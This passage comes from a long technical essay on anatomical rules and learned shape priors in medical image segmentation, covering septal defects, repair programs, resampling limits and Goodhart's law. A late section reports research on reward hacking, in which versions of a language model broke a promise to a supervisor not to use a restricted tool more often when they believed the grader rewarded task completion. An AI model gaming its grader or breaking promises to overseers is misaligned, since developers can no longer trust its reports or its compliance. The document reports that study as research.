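| New hearts | 19.6% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Changes to the whole heart | 21.6% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| One ventricle replaced | 15.1% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Replacing one ventricle gave the fewest topological faults, and each measurement on its own followed the real distribution. This method still had the lowest precision because the combinations of measurements did not follow the real distribution. The model tends to generate a ventricle of common size even when the rest of the heart is unusual, so it can pair an enlarged right ventricle with a left one of ordinary size.

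The drop in precision is small, and the comparison rests on only 47 real hearts. Kadry and colleagues say unusual combinations could expose device failures that would not appear in any scanned heart, but they warn that implausible hearts could give misleading estimates of a device's safety.

The wrong mix of generated hearts can mislead engineers even if every heart is realistic. Suppose a new valve leaks in all hearts with a very large right ventricle. If 10% of patients have such a heart but only 4% of the generated hearts do, the simulated trial will find leaks in 4% of cases instead of 10%. Checking the hearts one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

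## Rules that reject real anatomy, and learned priors in their place

Adding rules and tightening existing ones can catch more wrong masks, and some developers already use longer lists of rules for whole-body scans. *Towards Unifying Anatomy Segmentation* (2023) cleans up automatically generated CT labels by counting ribs, separating left from right, keeping only the largest piece of a structure, and checking the labels against the patient's sex. These rules correct common mistakes, but they could also reject correct masks of people who have an extra rib or a small second spleen.

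Each new rule has its own exceptions. Suppose a list has 50 rules, and each is false for one patient in 1,000. If the exceptions are independent, 4.9% of patients (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>) break at least one rule.

### A rule that closes a real hole

A ventricular septal defect is a hole in the wall between the left and right ventricles. The hole lets oxygen-poor blood mix with oxygen-rich blood (*Cardiac MRI Semantic Segmentation for Ventricles and Myocardium using Deep Learning*, 2025). In a short-axis slice through the hole, the ring of muscle has a gap and the two ventricles meet.

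Painchaud and colleagues' rules forbid the left ventricle from touching either the right ventricle or the background. Consider the possible labels for the pixels in the gap:

- **Left ventricle:** the left ventricle touches the right one at the far side of the gap, so the mask fails.
- **Right ventricle:** the two ventricles touch at the near side, so the mask fails.
- **Background:** the left ventricle touches the background, so the mask fails.
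- **Muscle:** the mask passes, but the defect has disappeared.

A correct mask of this patient therefore fails, and the program tries to repair it. The repaired mask has to pass, so the program must put muscle between the ventricles. This follows from the published rules, but the study did not test it.

A repair that fills a real defect would barely change the usual scores. A complete ring of muscle 10 mm thick around a ventricle 50 mm wide has an area of π(35² − 25²), or 1,885 mm². A defect 8 mm wide removes about 80 mm², leaving 1,805 mm². If the repair fills the defect and changes nothing else, the Dice score for the muscle is 2 × 1,805 / (1,805 + 1,885) = 0.98. Two experts usually agree less closely than that, yet the repaired mask would hide the defect from a surgeon planning to close it.

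The contact rule has no cutoff that its designers could loosen. A small training set may also lack the patients who would expose a false rule. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients has a 90% chance of including no one with the condition.

### Other patients who break simple rules

A horseshoe kidney is two kidneys joined into a single organ. In *Kidney segmentation in neck-to-knee body MRI of 40,000 UK Biobank participants*, Langner, Östling and colleagues (2020) describe a program that treats the two largest connected pieces in a mask as the left and right kidneys. In a correct mask of a horseshoe kidney, the largest piece contains both kidneys, and there may be no second piece.

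The program also rates each mask for signs of error, such as a jagged shape or too many stray voxels. Langner and colleagues used these ratings to exclude about 5% of results, which left measurements for 37,468 people. This is sensible for a collection too large to inspect by hand, and they warn that a high rating does not guarantee a correct mask. But people with fused or cystic kidneys are more likely to be excluded, so the remaining data are skewed towards ordinary kidneys.

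When a patient's organs are reversed (situs inversus), a strict rule can reject the right mask and accept the wrong one. Both of Rassekh's tools swapped the liver and spleen labels in the flipped scan. A rule that the liver must be on the right would accept their masks, because the liver label is still on the right, and would reject a correct one. Rassekh suggests checking the positions of large organs before using a mask. That check has to use the scan, because the swapped labels are in the usual places.

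Surgery also creates exceptions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario*, collected CT scans from 413 patients with abdominal disease. Surgeons had removed at least one whole organ from 74 of them. A rule that every patient has a gallbladder would be wrong for many people in such a group.

Atypical anatomy can be common. *Automatic rating of incomplete hippocampal inversions evaluated across multiple cohorts* (2024) studies an atypical form of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. About 20% of people have this form. Hearts with only one working ventricle are much rarer, occurring in 3.1 to 4.9 per 10,000 live births according to *SV-Cine*.

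| Anatomy | How common | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete hippocampal inversion | About 20% of people | The hippocampus has its typical shape |
| Whole organ removed | 74 of 413 patients in one hospital collection | Every organ is present |
| Single working ventricle | 3.1–4.9 per 10,000 live births | Both ventricles are fully developed |
| Reversed organs | About 1 in 10,000 people | The liver is on the right |

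### Missed errors and false alarms

One way to fix the contact rule would be to allow the ventricles to touch along a short stretch. The designer then has to choose a limit. Suppose a clinic for congenital heart disease checks 1,000 masks. In 50 of them, the ventricles touch because the patient has a septal defect and the mask shows it correctly. In another 100, the patient's wall is intact but the network has left a false gap. The other 850 masks are correct and show no contact. With invented but reasonable widths for the gaps, the results might look like this:

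| Widest contact allowed | Real defects rejected (false alarms) | False gaps accepted (missed errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 50 | 0 |
| 3 mm | 40 | 50 |
| 6 mm | 20 | 75 |
| 9 mm | 5 | 90 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 |

If the limit is *t*, the false alarms are the real defects wider than *t*, and the missed errors are the false gaps no wider than *t*. Lowering *t* can only increase the number of false alarms and reduce the number of missed errors. Both can be zero only if every false gap is wider than every real defect. In this example, 15 real defects and 15 false gaps are between 6 and 9 mm wide, so no limit can separate them.

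A second rule about the mask, such as one about the gap's position, would help if real and false gaps usually differed in that respect. Like any rule that ignores the scan, it could not separate them completely. The scan shows the difference, with blood in a real gap and muscle in a false one.

The best limit depends on what happens to rejected masks. With a limit of zero, a doctor would review 150 masks and find 100 errors, which may be a good use of time. An automatic repair would close 100 false gaps but also 50 real defects. The false-alarm rate would be 5.6% overall (50 of 900 correct masks) but 100% for patients with a septal defect.

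### Learning shapes from examples

Learned priors can replace written rules for organs, as they do for poses, but they are learned from experts' masks instead of recorded movement. Bohlender and colleagues describe an early type, the active shape model. Its designers mark the same points on every training outline, then calculate the average shape and the main ways in which shapes differ from it. The model allows new shapes that differ from the average in those ways, within set limits. A later, probabilistic version loosens the limits to allow shapes further from the average.

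Oktay, Ferrante and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomically Constrained Neural Networks (ACNN)*, brought this idea to neural networks. They first trained an autoencoder to compress each heart mask into a code of 64 numbers. They then trained a segmentation network with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pixels}} + \lambda\,\lVert f(\hat{y}) - f(y) \rVert^2,$$

plus a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. Here *ŷ* is the predicted mask, *y* is the expert's mask, *f* turns a mask into its code, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A mask with the wrong overall shape has a different code from the expert's, so the network pays for that error even if few pixels are wrong.

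The main experiment used MRI scans of 1,200 healthy people, 200 of them for testing. Compared with the same network without the shape penalty, ACNN raised the Dice score from 0.923 to 0.939 for the left ventricle and from 0.773 to 0.811 for the muscle. The Hausdorff distance for the muscle fell from 10.2 to 7.3 mm. Simulating patient movement in the training images accounted for part of the difference, raising the muscle's Dice score to 0.785 without the shape penalty.

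The penalty applies only during training, so it is a soft constraint. ACNN still produced invalid slices in Painchaud and colleagues' test. The 64-number code also leaves out a lot of detail. When Oktay and colleagues predicted the code from the scan and turned it directly into a mask, the Dice score was only 0.734.

Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Post-DAE*, apply the prior after segmentation instead. They damage expert masks by adding and removing random shapes, thickening or thinning structures, and scrambling labels near the edges. They then train a denoising autoencoder to recover the original masks. The autoencoder can correct the output of any segmentation method because it doesn't use the image.

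Poor masks of the lungs in chest X-rays improved most. One set's Dice score rose from 0.781 to 0.865, and its Hausdorff distance fell by about two-thirds. For the best lung and heart masks from a similar method, Dice fell slightly, from 0.956 to 0.951, but the Hausdorff distance improved by 16%. On heart MRI, a very inaccurate set of masks improved only from 0.46 to 0.47; masks that inaccurate give the autoencoder little information about the real shape.

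A newer model, *CNVAE* (Jiang, Le Folgoc and Angelini, 2026), describes a mask with seven groups of hidden variables, from coarse features to fine ones, so it can keep details that a single short code would lose. One version generates a mask directly from the scan, while the other corrects another network's mask without using the scan.

Jiang and colleagues tested both on the ACDC heart scans, using nine of the yes-or-no rules on holes, pieces and contacts.

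| Method | Valid masks | Dice (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary networks, average | 73.6% | 90.8 |
| U-Net with an ACNN-style penalty | 85.3% | 91.5 |
| CNVAE, from the scan | 99.2% | 90.6 |
| CNVAE, correcting other masks | 98.0% | 90.8 |

CNVAE learned to satisfy the nine rules almost every time without having them built in. Its masks were about as accurate as those of the ordinary networks, which broke the rules far more often. Even among the experts' reference masks, only 99.7% satisfied all nine rules, and the rest failed because of either unusual anatomy or drawing mistakes.

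The correcting version did less well on a network not used in its training. It raised the share of valid masks from 27.6% to 89.9%, but the Dice score fell from 90.3 to 89.0. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that its corrections may not match the patient's anatomy, because it has no access to the scan.

### Whatever is rare looks wrong

A learned prior can exclude septal defects without anyone writing a rule against them. If every training mask shows an intact septum, the prior learns that all hearts have one. The exceptions it allows then depend on which patients were in the training set rather than on the designer's choices.

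Larrazabal and colleagues tested this with X-rays from 38 people with tuberculosis, which can fill part of a lung with fluid. Experts had drawn two kinds of lung mask, one covering only the dark, air-filled area and the other covering the lung's expected shape, which the expert estimated by mirroring the healthy side. Post-DAE, which had been trained on mostly normal lungs, brought the masks of the air-filled area significantly closer to the expected shapes, but it could not restore the whole lung in the most extreme cases.

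The researchers call this both an advantage and a limitation. It helps someone who wants the full outline of the lung but would mislead a doctor measuring how much of the lung still contains air.

Probability theory shows how rarity and evidence should combine. For a rare and a common anatomy,

$$\frac{P(\text{rare} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{common} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{rare})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{common})} \times \frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{common})}.$$

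Strong evidence can overcome a strong prior. Suppose the rare anatomy occurs in one person in 10,000. If the scan is 1,000 times more likely under the rare anatomy than under the common one, the probability that the person has the rare anatomy is still only 9%. If the scan is 100,000 times more likely, that probability rises to 91%. But Post-DAE and the correcting version of CNVAE don't use the scan, so their only evidence is the mask they receive. And if a model has learned to give an anatomy zero probability, no scan can raise it.

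Segmentation networks don't calculate these probabilities explicitly, but they learn what is usual. Of Rassekh's two tools, CADS was trained on 22,022 scans, about 18 times as many as TotalSegmentator. At a rate of one in 10,000, only about two of those scans would show reversed organs. CADS was no better than TotalSegmentator at finding the liver on flipped scans. Its average Dice scores against its own masks of the original scans were 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for TotalSegmentator.

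Developers often flip training images to add variety, but both tools trained without flipped images. A flipped left kidney looks like a right kidney, so its label would be wrong. Rassekh proposes swapping the left and right labels when flipping the images, though he did not test this. A flipped scan also only approximates a real patient with situs inversus. *SV-Cine* provides some practical evidence from real patients. It used TotalSegmentator to label the liver and lungs in its training scans, and re-annotated the patients with situs inversus by hand.

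Luo and colleagues measured how the surgical removal of an organ affects the accuracy of seven segmentation networks. They trained the networks on 220 patients who had not had an organ removed, then tested them on the 74 who had. nnU-Net labelled a missing organ as present in 63% of cases, averaged over eight organs. The other networks did so in 60% to 94%. nnU-Net's overall Dice score was 80.6 out of 100 for these patients, compared with 86.7 for patients without surgery.

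All seven networks falsely segmented removed prostates less often than removed gallbladders. For nnU-Net, the rates were 24% and 68%. The networks had probably learned from many scans without a prostate, since 41% of the patients in the collection were women, and this likely explains the difference. It does not explain why nnU-Net falsely segmented removed right kidneys in only 33% of cases, since both sexes have that organ. Some of these rates probably come from very few patients.

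If the training data cause the problem, adding scans of unusual patients should help. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) inspected 40 scans on which two networks disagreed unusually strongly, and found that both made errors on horseshoe kidneys. It corrected the faulty masks and added them to the training set. The network handled cysts and unusual organ sizes better after the training set included more scans with disease. This approach works for conditions common enough that scans of them can be collected.

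Some priors also rely on patients being similar at different hospitals. *Learning a Sampling-Free Variational DNN Plugin from Tiny Training Sets* (Pal and Awate, 2026) presents a method that learns from only 100 to 200 masks and corrects segmentations from unfamiliar scanners and hospitals. The method assumes that an organ's shape changes little between scanners or hospitals, which is reasonable when only the equipment differs, but less so when one hospital treats adults with common heart disease and another treats children born with heart defects.

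### Priors that use the scan or the diagnosis

The best reply to these objections is that a prior can vary between patients. Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI the Anatomy Behind the Scan*, deform a learned template of the organs to fit each patient, then use it to guide the segmentation. This improved Dice scores and Hausdorff distances for abdominal organs, vertebrae and ribs.

Deforming a template works for an organ that is larger or further to one side than usual. But a smooth, reversible deformation can't open a hole in a wall or merge two chambers, so hearts with different structures need different templates. A model called SDF4CHD learns a template for each diagnosis, then deforms it to create varied hearts. *SV-Cine* had only 11 real single-ventricle hearts for development, so it used SDF4CHD to help generate 500 synthetic scans of congenital heart disease.

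They also gave the segmentation network the diagnosis as three yes-or-no answers: whether the left ventricle is underdeveloped, whether the right one is, and whether the heart has a single ventricle. A small network turns these answers into two sets of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the segmentation network's internal signals *h*:

$$h \rightarrow \gamma h + \beta.$$

The same scan can therefore produce different masks for different diagnoses. The table gives the median Dice score for the right ventricle in 20 patients.

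| Network | Dice, right ventricle |
|---|---|
| *SV-Cine* | 0.72 |
| *SV-Cine* without synthetic hearts | 0.36 |
| nnU-Net, with the same training data | 0.33 |
| *SV-Cine* without pretraining | 0.24 |
| *SV-Cine* without the diagnosis | 0.14 |
| The original network, trained on another heart dataset | 0.00 |

Removing the diagnosis hurt performance more than removing either the synthetic hearts or the pretraining. The exact size of the effect may be specific to this network, because nnU-Net scored 0.33 without the diagnosis. Another network sometimes drew two ventricles in patients who had only one working ventricle, a mistake that would satisfy a rule requiring two.

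The diagnosis did not remove the need for suitable training data. In 19 patients from a children's hospital, the Dice score for the right ventricle was 0.73, but the score for the left ventricle fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The researchers suggest that the left ventricle score fell because more of these patients had a dominant right ventricle, which was underrepresented in training.

The method also requires a diagnosis before segmentation starts. Patients with a single ventricle usually have one, but the researchers note that the method can't directly help diagnose a patient whom doctors have not yet assessed. If nobody had found a patient's septal defect, a prior that depended on the diagnosis would still favour an intact wall.

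## What repair and optimisation do to the errors that remain

Passing the same list of rules means something different depending on how the rules are used. A hospital can use them to reject masks, so that a person redraws each one that fails, or it can have a program repair the failures. Developers can go further and train a network to satisfy the rules, or let a program generate masks until one passes.

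### One hundred masks, rejected or repaired

Suppose a network segments 100 hearts and gets 20 wrong. The rules catch 14 of the 20 and never reject a correct mask. (These numbers are invented.)

If the hospital rejects the 14 masks that fail, 86 remain and 6 of them are wrong. If a program repairs the 14 instead, and half of its repairs are correct, the other seven become well-formed hearts with the wrong size or position. All 100 masks then pass, and 13 of them are wrong.

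| What happens to failures | Masks delivered | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| A person redraws them | 86, plus 14 redrawn | 6 of the 86 | 7% |
| A program repairs them | 100 | 13 | 13% |

The repair gives seven more patients a correct mask without anyone having to draw it. But every mask now passes, so a pass no longer helps a doctor judge whether a mask is correct. A doctor used to the old system, where 7% of passing masks were wrong, would now trust the masks too much.

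If the program corrects a share *r* of the 14 failing masks, 6 + 14(1 − *r*) masks are still wrong. It would have to correct 13 of the 14 to reduce the error rate to 7%. Even a perfect repair program leaves six errors, because it doesn't change masks that already pass. A program that makes every failing mask valid but none correct leaves all 20 errors and removes the failed checks, which were the only sign that 14 of the masks were wrong.

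### Keeping the failure flag

The remedy takes little extra work, because the program already has to test the original mask and can record the result and show it alongside the repaired mask. In the example, 7% of the 86 unflagged masks are wrong, compared with 50% of the 14 flagged ones. A doctor with time to review 14 masks would find seven errors by choosing the flagged ones, but only about two by choosing at random.

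The program could also record how much it changed each mask, since filling a one-pixel hole is less worrying than redrawing most of the heart. Neither record helps with the six errors that broke no rule.

A repair is also less likely to produce a valid but wrong mask if it uses the scan. In their 2025 study of ultrasound videos, Judge and colleagues tested this on 22 of the 128 test videos, each of which still broke a rule after training, by briefly continuing the same reward-based training on each one. Across all 128 videos, the share that was consistent over time rose from 88.3% to 93.0%. The average Hausdorff distance fell from 5.0 to 4.7 mm, and valve mistakes from 1.2 to 1.0 per heartbeat. The masks broke fewer rules without moving away from the real heart, though each repair took 97 seconds instead of the usual 1.3.

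### Drawing masks until one passes

Some networks can produce several different masks for the same scan, so a program can keep drawing masks until one passes. Suppose each draw in the example is independent, with an 80% chance of being correct, a 6% chance of being wrong but valid, and a 14% chance of failing. The first mask to pass is correct with probability 80/86, or 93%. Every patient gets a mask and about seven in 100 are wrong, which is a better result than the repair program's.

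Allowing more attempts does not raise the 93%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this ceiling exists whenever a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, however much computing power is available. The study looked at computer programs checked by tests. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

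The ceiling is lower for difficult scans. If each draw from a blurred scan has a 10% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being wrong but valid, the first mask to pass is correct only 25% of the time. Getting a mask that passes takes 2.5 attempts on average, compared with 1.2 in the first case, so the number of attempts is worth recording as another warning sign.

Choosing the highest-scoring mask is riskier than accepting the first one that passes. Suppose a score rewards smooth, round hearts, and one draw in 100 is a perfectly smooth heart in the wrong place that outscores every other mask. The program picks such a heart 1% of the time with one draw, about 10% with ten draws, and 63% with 100 draws (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). With more draws, the winning score rises, but the chosen mask is more likely to be wrong.

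This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a stand-in for what you want tends to produce perverse results. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. One of its examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

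### Training on a pass

Training can also produce a network whose 100 masks all satisfy the rules. Checking the rules would then not show whether six of the masks were wrong or 25. There is no failure flag to keep either, because the network no longer produces the invalid masks that would trigger one. A developer could partly replace the flag by also running the old network and recording which scans make it break a rule.

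Judge and colleagues (2024) treated masks that passed their ten rules as gold standards and gave every pixel in them the highest possible reward. In the example, this would reinforce the six valid but wrong masks as strongly as the 80 correct ones. Accuracy still improved in their study, probably because most of the valid masks were good.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of side effect in a small simulation. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but each action also has a trait that may be correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The study predicts these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success.

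Rewarding validity should improve the position of heart masks mainly when valid masks also tend to be in the right place. This could explain why, in the 2025 study, rewarding anatomy alone raised the average Dice score from 92.2 to 93.5 but barely reduced valve mistakes.

### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and the robot improves its objective as far as those resources allow.

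Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers ask for revenue and engagement only, because these are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

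| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. But it keeps taking resources from the other two attributes after the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

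Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective.

They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when further increases in an attribute bring less benefit or take more resources. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the damage stops growing when diversity and well-being reach zero.

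#### Does this apply to a heart mask?

If the anatomical rules are treated as the robot's objective, and the heart's position and size as the missing attributes, most of the model's assumptions do not hold.

A correct mask is both valid and correctly positioned, so a network doesn't have to misplace the heart to draw it without holes. The two goals can still conflict somewhat during training. Judge and colleagues added a reward for valve position and describe the slight loss of validity that followed as a trade-off. The harm to the mask also has a limit, since a Dice score can't fall below zero.

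A rule usually stops affecting training once the mask satisfies it, whereas the robot always wants more. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained-CNN Losses for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, use a penalty that requires a structure's size *V* to be between *a* and *b*:

$$
\mathcal{C}(V) = \begin{cases} (V-a)^2 & \text{if } V < a, \\ (V-b)^2 & \text{if } V > b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
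$$

Anywhere between the limits, the penalty is flat and has no effect on the network.

Finally, the main loss does depend on position and size, since on a labelled scan it penalises every pixel of a misplaced heart. The theorem's unlimited loss therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary segmentation network. The general warning still applies to unlabelled scans, where there is no main loss and training may reward only compliance with the rules.

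#### Holding the rest still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot can keep constant any attributes that its objective omits, or people can revise the objective as they see the results.

Segmentation researchers use versions of both. *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* corrects the topology of a new mask by minimising

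$$\frac{1}{V}\,\lVert f(X,\omega) - f(X,\omega') \rVert^2 + \lambda L_{\text{topo}},$$

where *X* is the scan, *V* the number of pixels, ω the network's original weights and ω′ the adjusted ones. The first term penalises any change to the network's output, so the correction should be no larger than the topology requires. In a similar way, Judge and colleagues reduce the reward as their network's predictions drift away from those of the original network. Their reward for valve position is an example of the other remedy, since it adds something that the rules had left out.

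They also varied the strength of the drift penalty in a smaller experiment with 5,000 videos. Reducing its weight from 0.015 to 0.001 raised the share of valid videos from 88.3% to 91.4%, but valve mistakes rose from 2.1 to 3.3 per heartbeat. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, in which the outputs satisfy more rules but locate the heart less accurately.

However, the evidence is weak. The same reduction lowered valve mistakes from 2.2 to 1.7 when the researchers encouraged less random variation in the masks during training, but left no valid videos when they encouraged more. The results for the 91.4% case are also identical to those listed under quite different settings, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

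### Could a better score mean a worse result?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving a stand-in, or proxy, could ever make the true result worse. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) be the true value of a policy π, which is a way of choosing actions, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) its score on the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

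In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more, so the proxy is hackable. If its score counts the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms never scores higher than another that is worth more, so the proxy is unhackable.

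That changes if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores only 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. When the list of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, other unhackable proxies always exist.

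For a single scan, true anatomical rules are unhackable if masks are judged only as correct or incorrect. A mask that breaks a true rule is never correct, so a mask that passes can't be worse than one that breaks a rule. This doesn't hold across several scans. Suppose network A draws two valid but wrong hearts, while network B draws one correct heart and one with a hole. A scores higher on the rules, with two passes to B's one, although only B has a correct mask. Similarly, the network that Judge and colleagues rewarded for anatomy produced more valid videos than nnU-Net but made more valve mistakes.

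Adding the pixel-by-pixel loss makes B score better on labelled scans, but the objective is still hackable because the definition covers every pair of possible networks, including pairs that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. A proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse than the base policy:

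$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this condition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

If the base policy is the network before training on the rules, Judge and colleagues' results show no sign of hacking. The network rewarded only for anatomy had a higher Dice score than the original and made fewer valve mistakes. The heart repair program did worse by this standard on Yang's masks because it lowered their Dice score.

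### Language models that follow their grader

The evidence that training can exploit a checker is stronger for language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. An automated grader scored the model's answers during the run, which did not include safety training.

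The researchers tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

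| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied between tests. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers, so a high score can't distinguish them.

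The experiment doesn't show that a segmentation network would exploit rules about hearts, because it relies on a model that can learn from documents what its grader rewards, and a segmentation network only processes images. But a network can learn the wrong thing without any information about its grader. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from instead of the signs of disease.

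### The case for training with rules

Developers who train with rules can reasonably reply that they use them as regularisers, extra terms in training that steer a network towards simpler or more typical solutions. A supervised network has little freedom to exploit the rules, because an expert has labelled every pixel of its training scans. If it moves or resizes the predicted heart to satisfy a rule, the main loss rises because the prediction fits those labels less well.

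Kervadec and colleagues trained a network to find the left ventricle using only 0.1% of the pixels labelled in full annotations and simple limits on the ventricle's size. It performed nearly as well as a network trained on full annotations. The labelled pixels came from inside the ventricle, so they marked its location, while the size limits restricted how far the predicted region could extend.

If there were no labels, a model could easily satisfy the size rule without locating a ventricle. The penalty measures size by adding up the probabilities of all the pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a probability of 5% everywhere gives a size of 500, which would satisfy limits of 400 and 600.

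*A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* tests the ring rule for heart muscle with different numbers of labelled images. One network learned only from the labels. A second also trained on its own predictions for 400 unlabelled images, and a third applied the ring rule to those images instead. The researchers slightly degraded all the images to make the task harder. Each cell gives the Dice score out of 100, followed by the share of masks with the right topology.

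| Labelled images | Labels only | Labels and own predictions | Labels and ring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.3; 59.8% | 78.6; 68.1% | 79.1; 80.5% |
| 40 | 82.1; 74.0% | 83.6; 80.8% | 83.5; 88.1% |
| 100 | 86.1; 85.9% | 87.2; 89.8% | 86.8; 93.6% |

The ring rule gave the best topology every time, with no sign that the network satisfied it at the expense of overlap. But the rule did not improve overlap much. The network trained on its own predictions had almost the same Dice scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the gain in overlap therefore seems to come from using more images. The rule's topology advantage over labels alone also shrank from 21 percentage points to 8 as the number of labels grew.

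The researchers first trained the network on labelled images so that its masks would be good enough for the rule to help. If a mask has two large pieces where there should be one, the rule doesn't indicate which piece is real.

### How labels, weights and search change the answer

Regularisers are easiest to justify when every training scan is labelled and the rules are true. The expert's mask then satisfies both the main loss and the rules, so training does not have to trade one off against the other.

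With few labels or poor images, the rules have more influence over the answer. In another experiment with the topological loss, the researchers took one badly corrupted image of a handwritten 3 and asked for three different topologies. They got three different shapes, each with the requested topology but not necessarily looking like a real digit. Where a heart scan is faint, the image similarly does little to constrain the shape.

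The weight on the rules matters most when a rule is false for a particular patient. Suppose an expert has correctly labelled a hole between the ventricles, which breaks the ring of muscle. Filling the hole would raise the main loss by 0.02, while leaving it open incurs a penalty of 1 for the broken ring. With a weight of 0.01, which the ring experiment used, the penalty adds 0.01 to the total loss, so leaving the hole open gives a lower total loss than filling it. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1, and the total loss is lower if the network fills the hole, contradicting the expert's label.

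Developers usually train many versions of a network and keep the best, and this search adds to the risk even if the finished network draws only one mask per scan. Judge and colleagues chose their final networks by the highest reward on a validation set separate from the training data. If that reward measured only anatomy, the choice would favour versions that satisfy the rules, wherever they put the valve. Developers could select for position as well if they kept a few dozen expert masks out of training and used them only to choose between versions.

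## Finding errors that pass every rule

A heart mask in the wrong place can pass every rule about shape, so finding the mistake requires other evidence. During testing, developers can compare the mask with one drawn by an expert. There is no expert mask for a new patient, but a hospital can still use annotated scans of other patients, other segmentation models, or earlier scans of the same person.

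### What one score misses

A single score can miss an error even when it compares a mask with an expert's. Reinke and colleagues identified 37 sources of such problems by repeatedly surveying 62 experts and asking other researchers for examples. In one illustration, two masks of the same structure have very different outlines but the same Dice score.

The Dice score also depends on the size of the structure being segmented. Leaving out one pixel of a four-pixel lesion gives a score of 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86, while leaving out one pixel of a 400-pixel organ gives 0.999. If a program adds up the pixels from all images before calculating one score, as one popular software library did by default, large organs can hide errors in small ones.

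Extra and missing pixels also affect the Dice score slightly differently. For a structure of 100 pixels, a mask with 20 extra pixels scores 0.91 and a mask with 20 missing scores 0.89. In radiotherapy, drawing a tumour too large exposes healthy tissue to radiation, and drawing it too small leaves part of it untreated. Reporting the error in volume would show which mistake the model makes.

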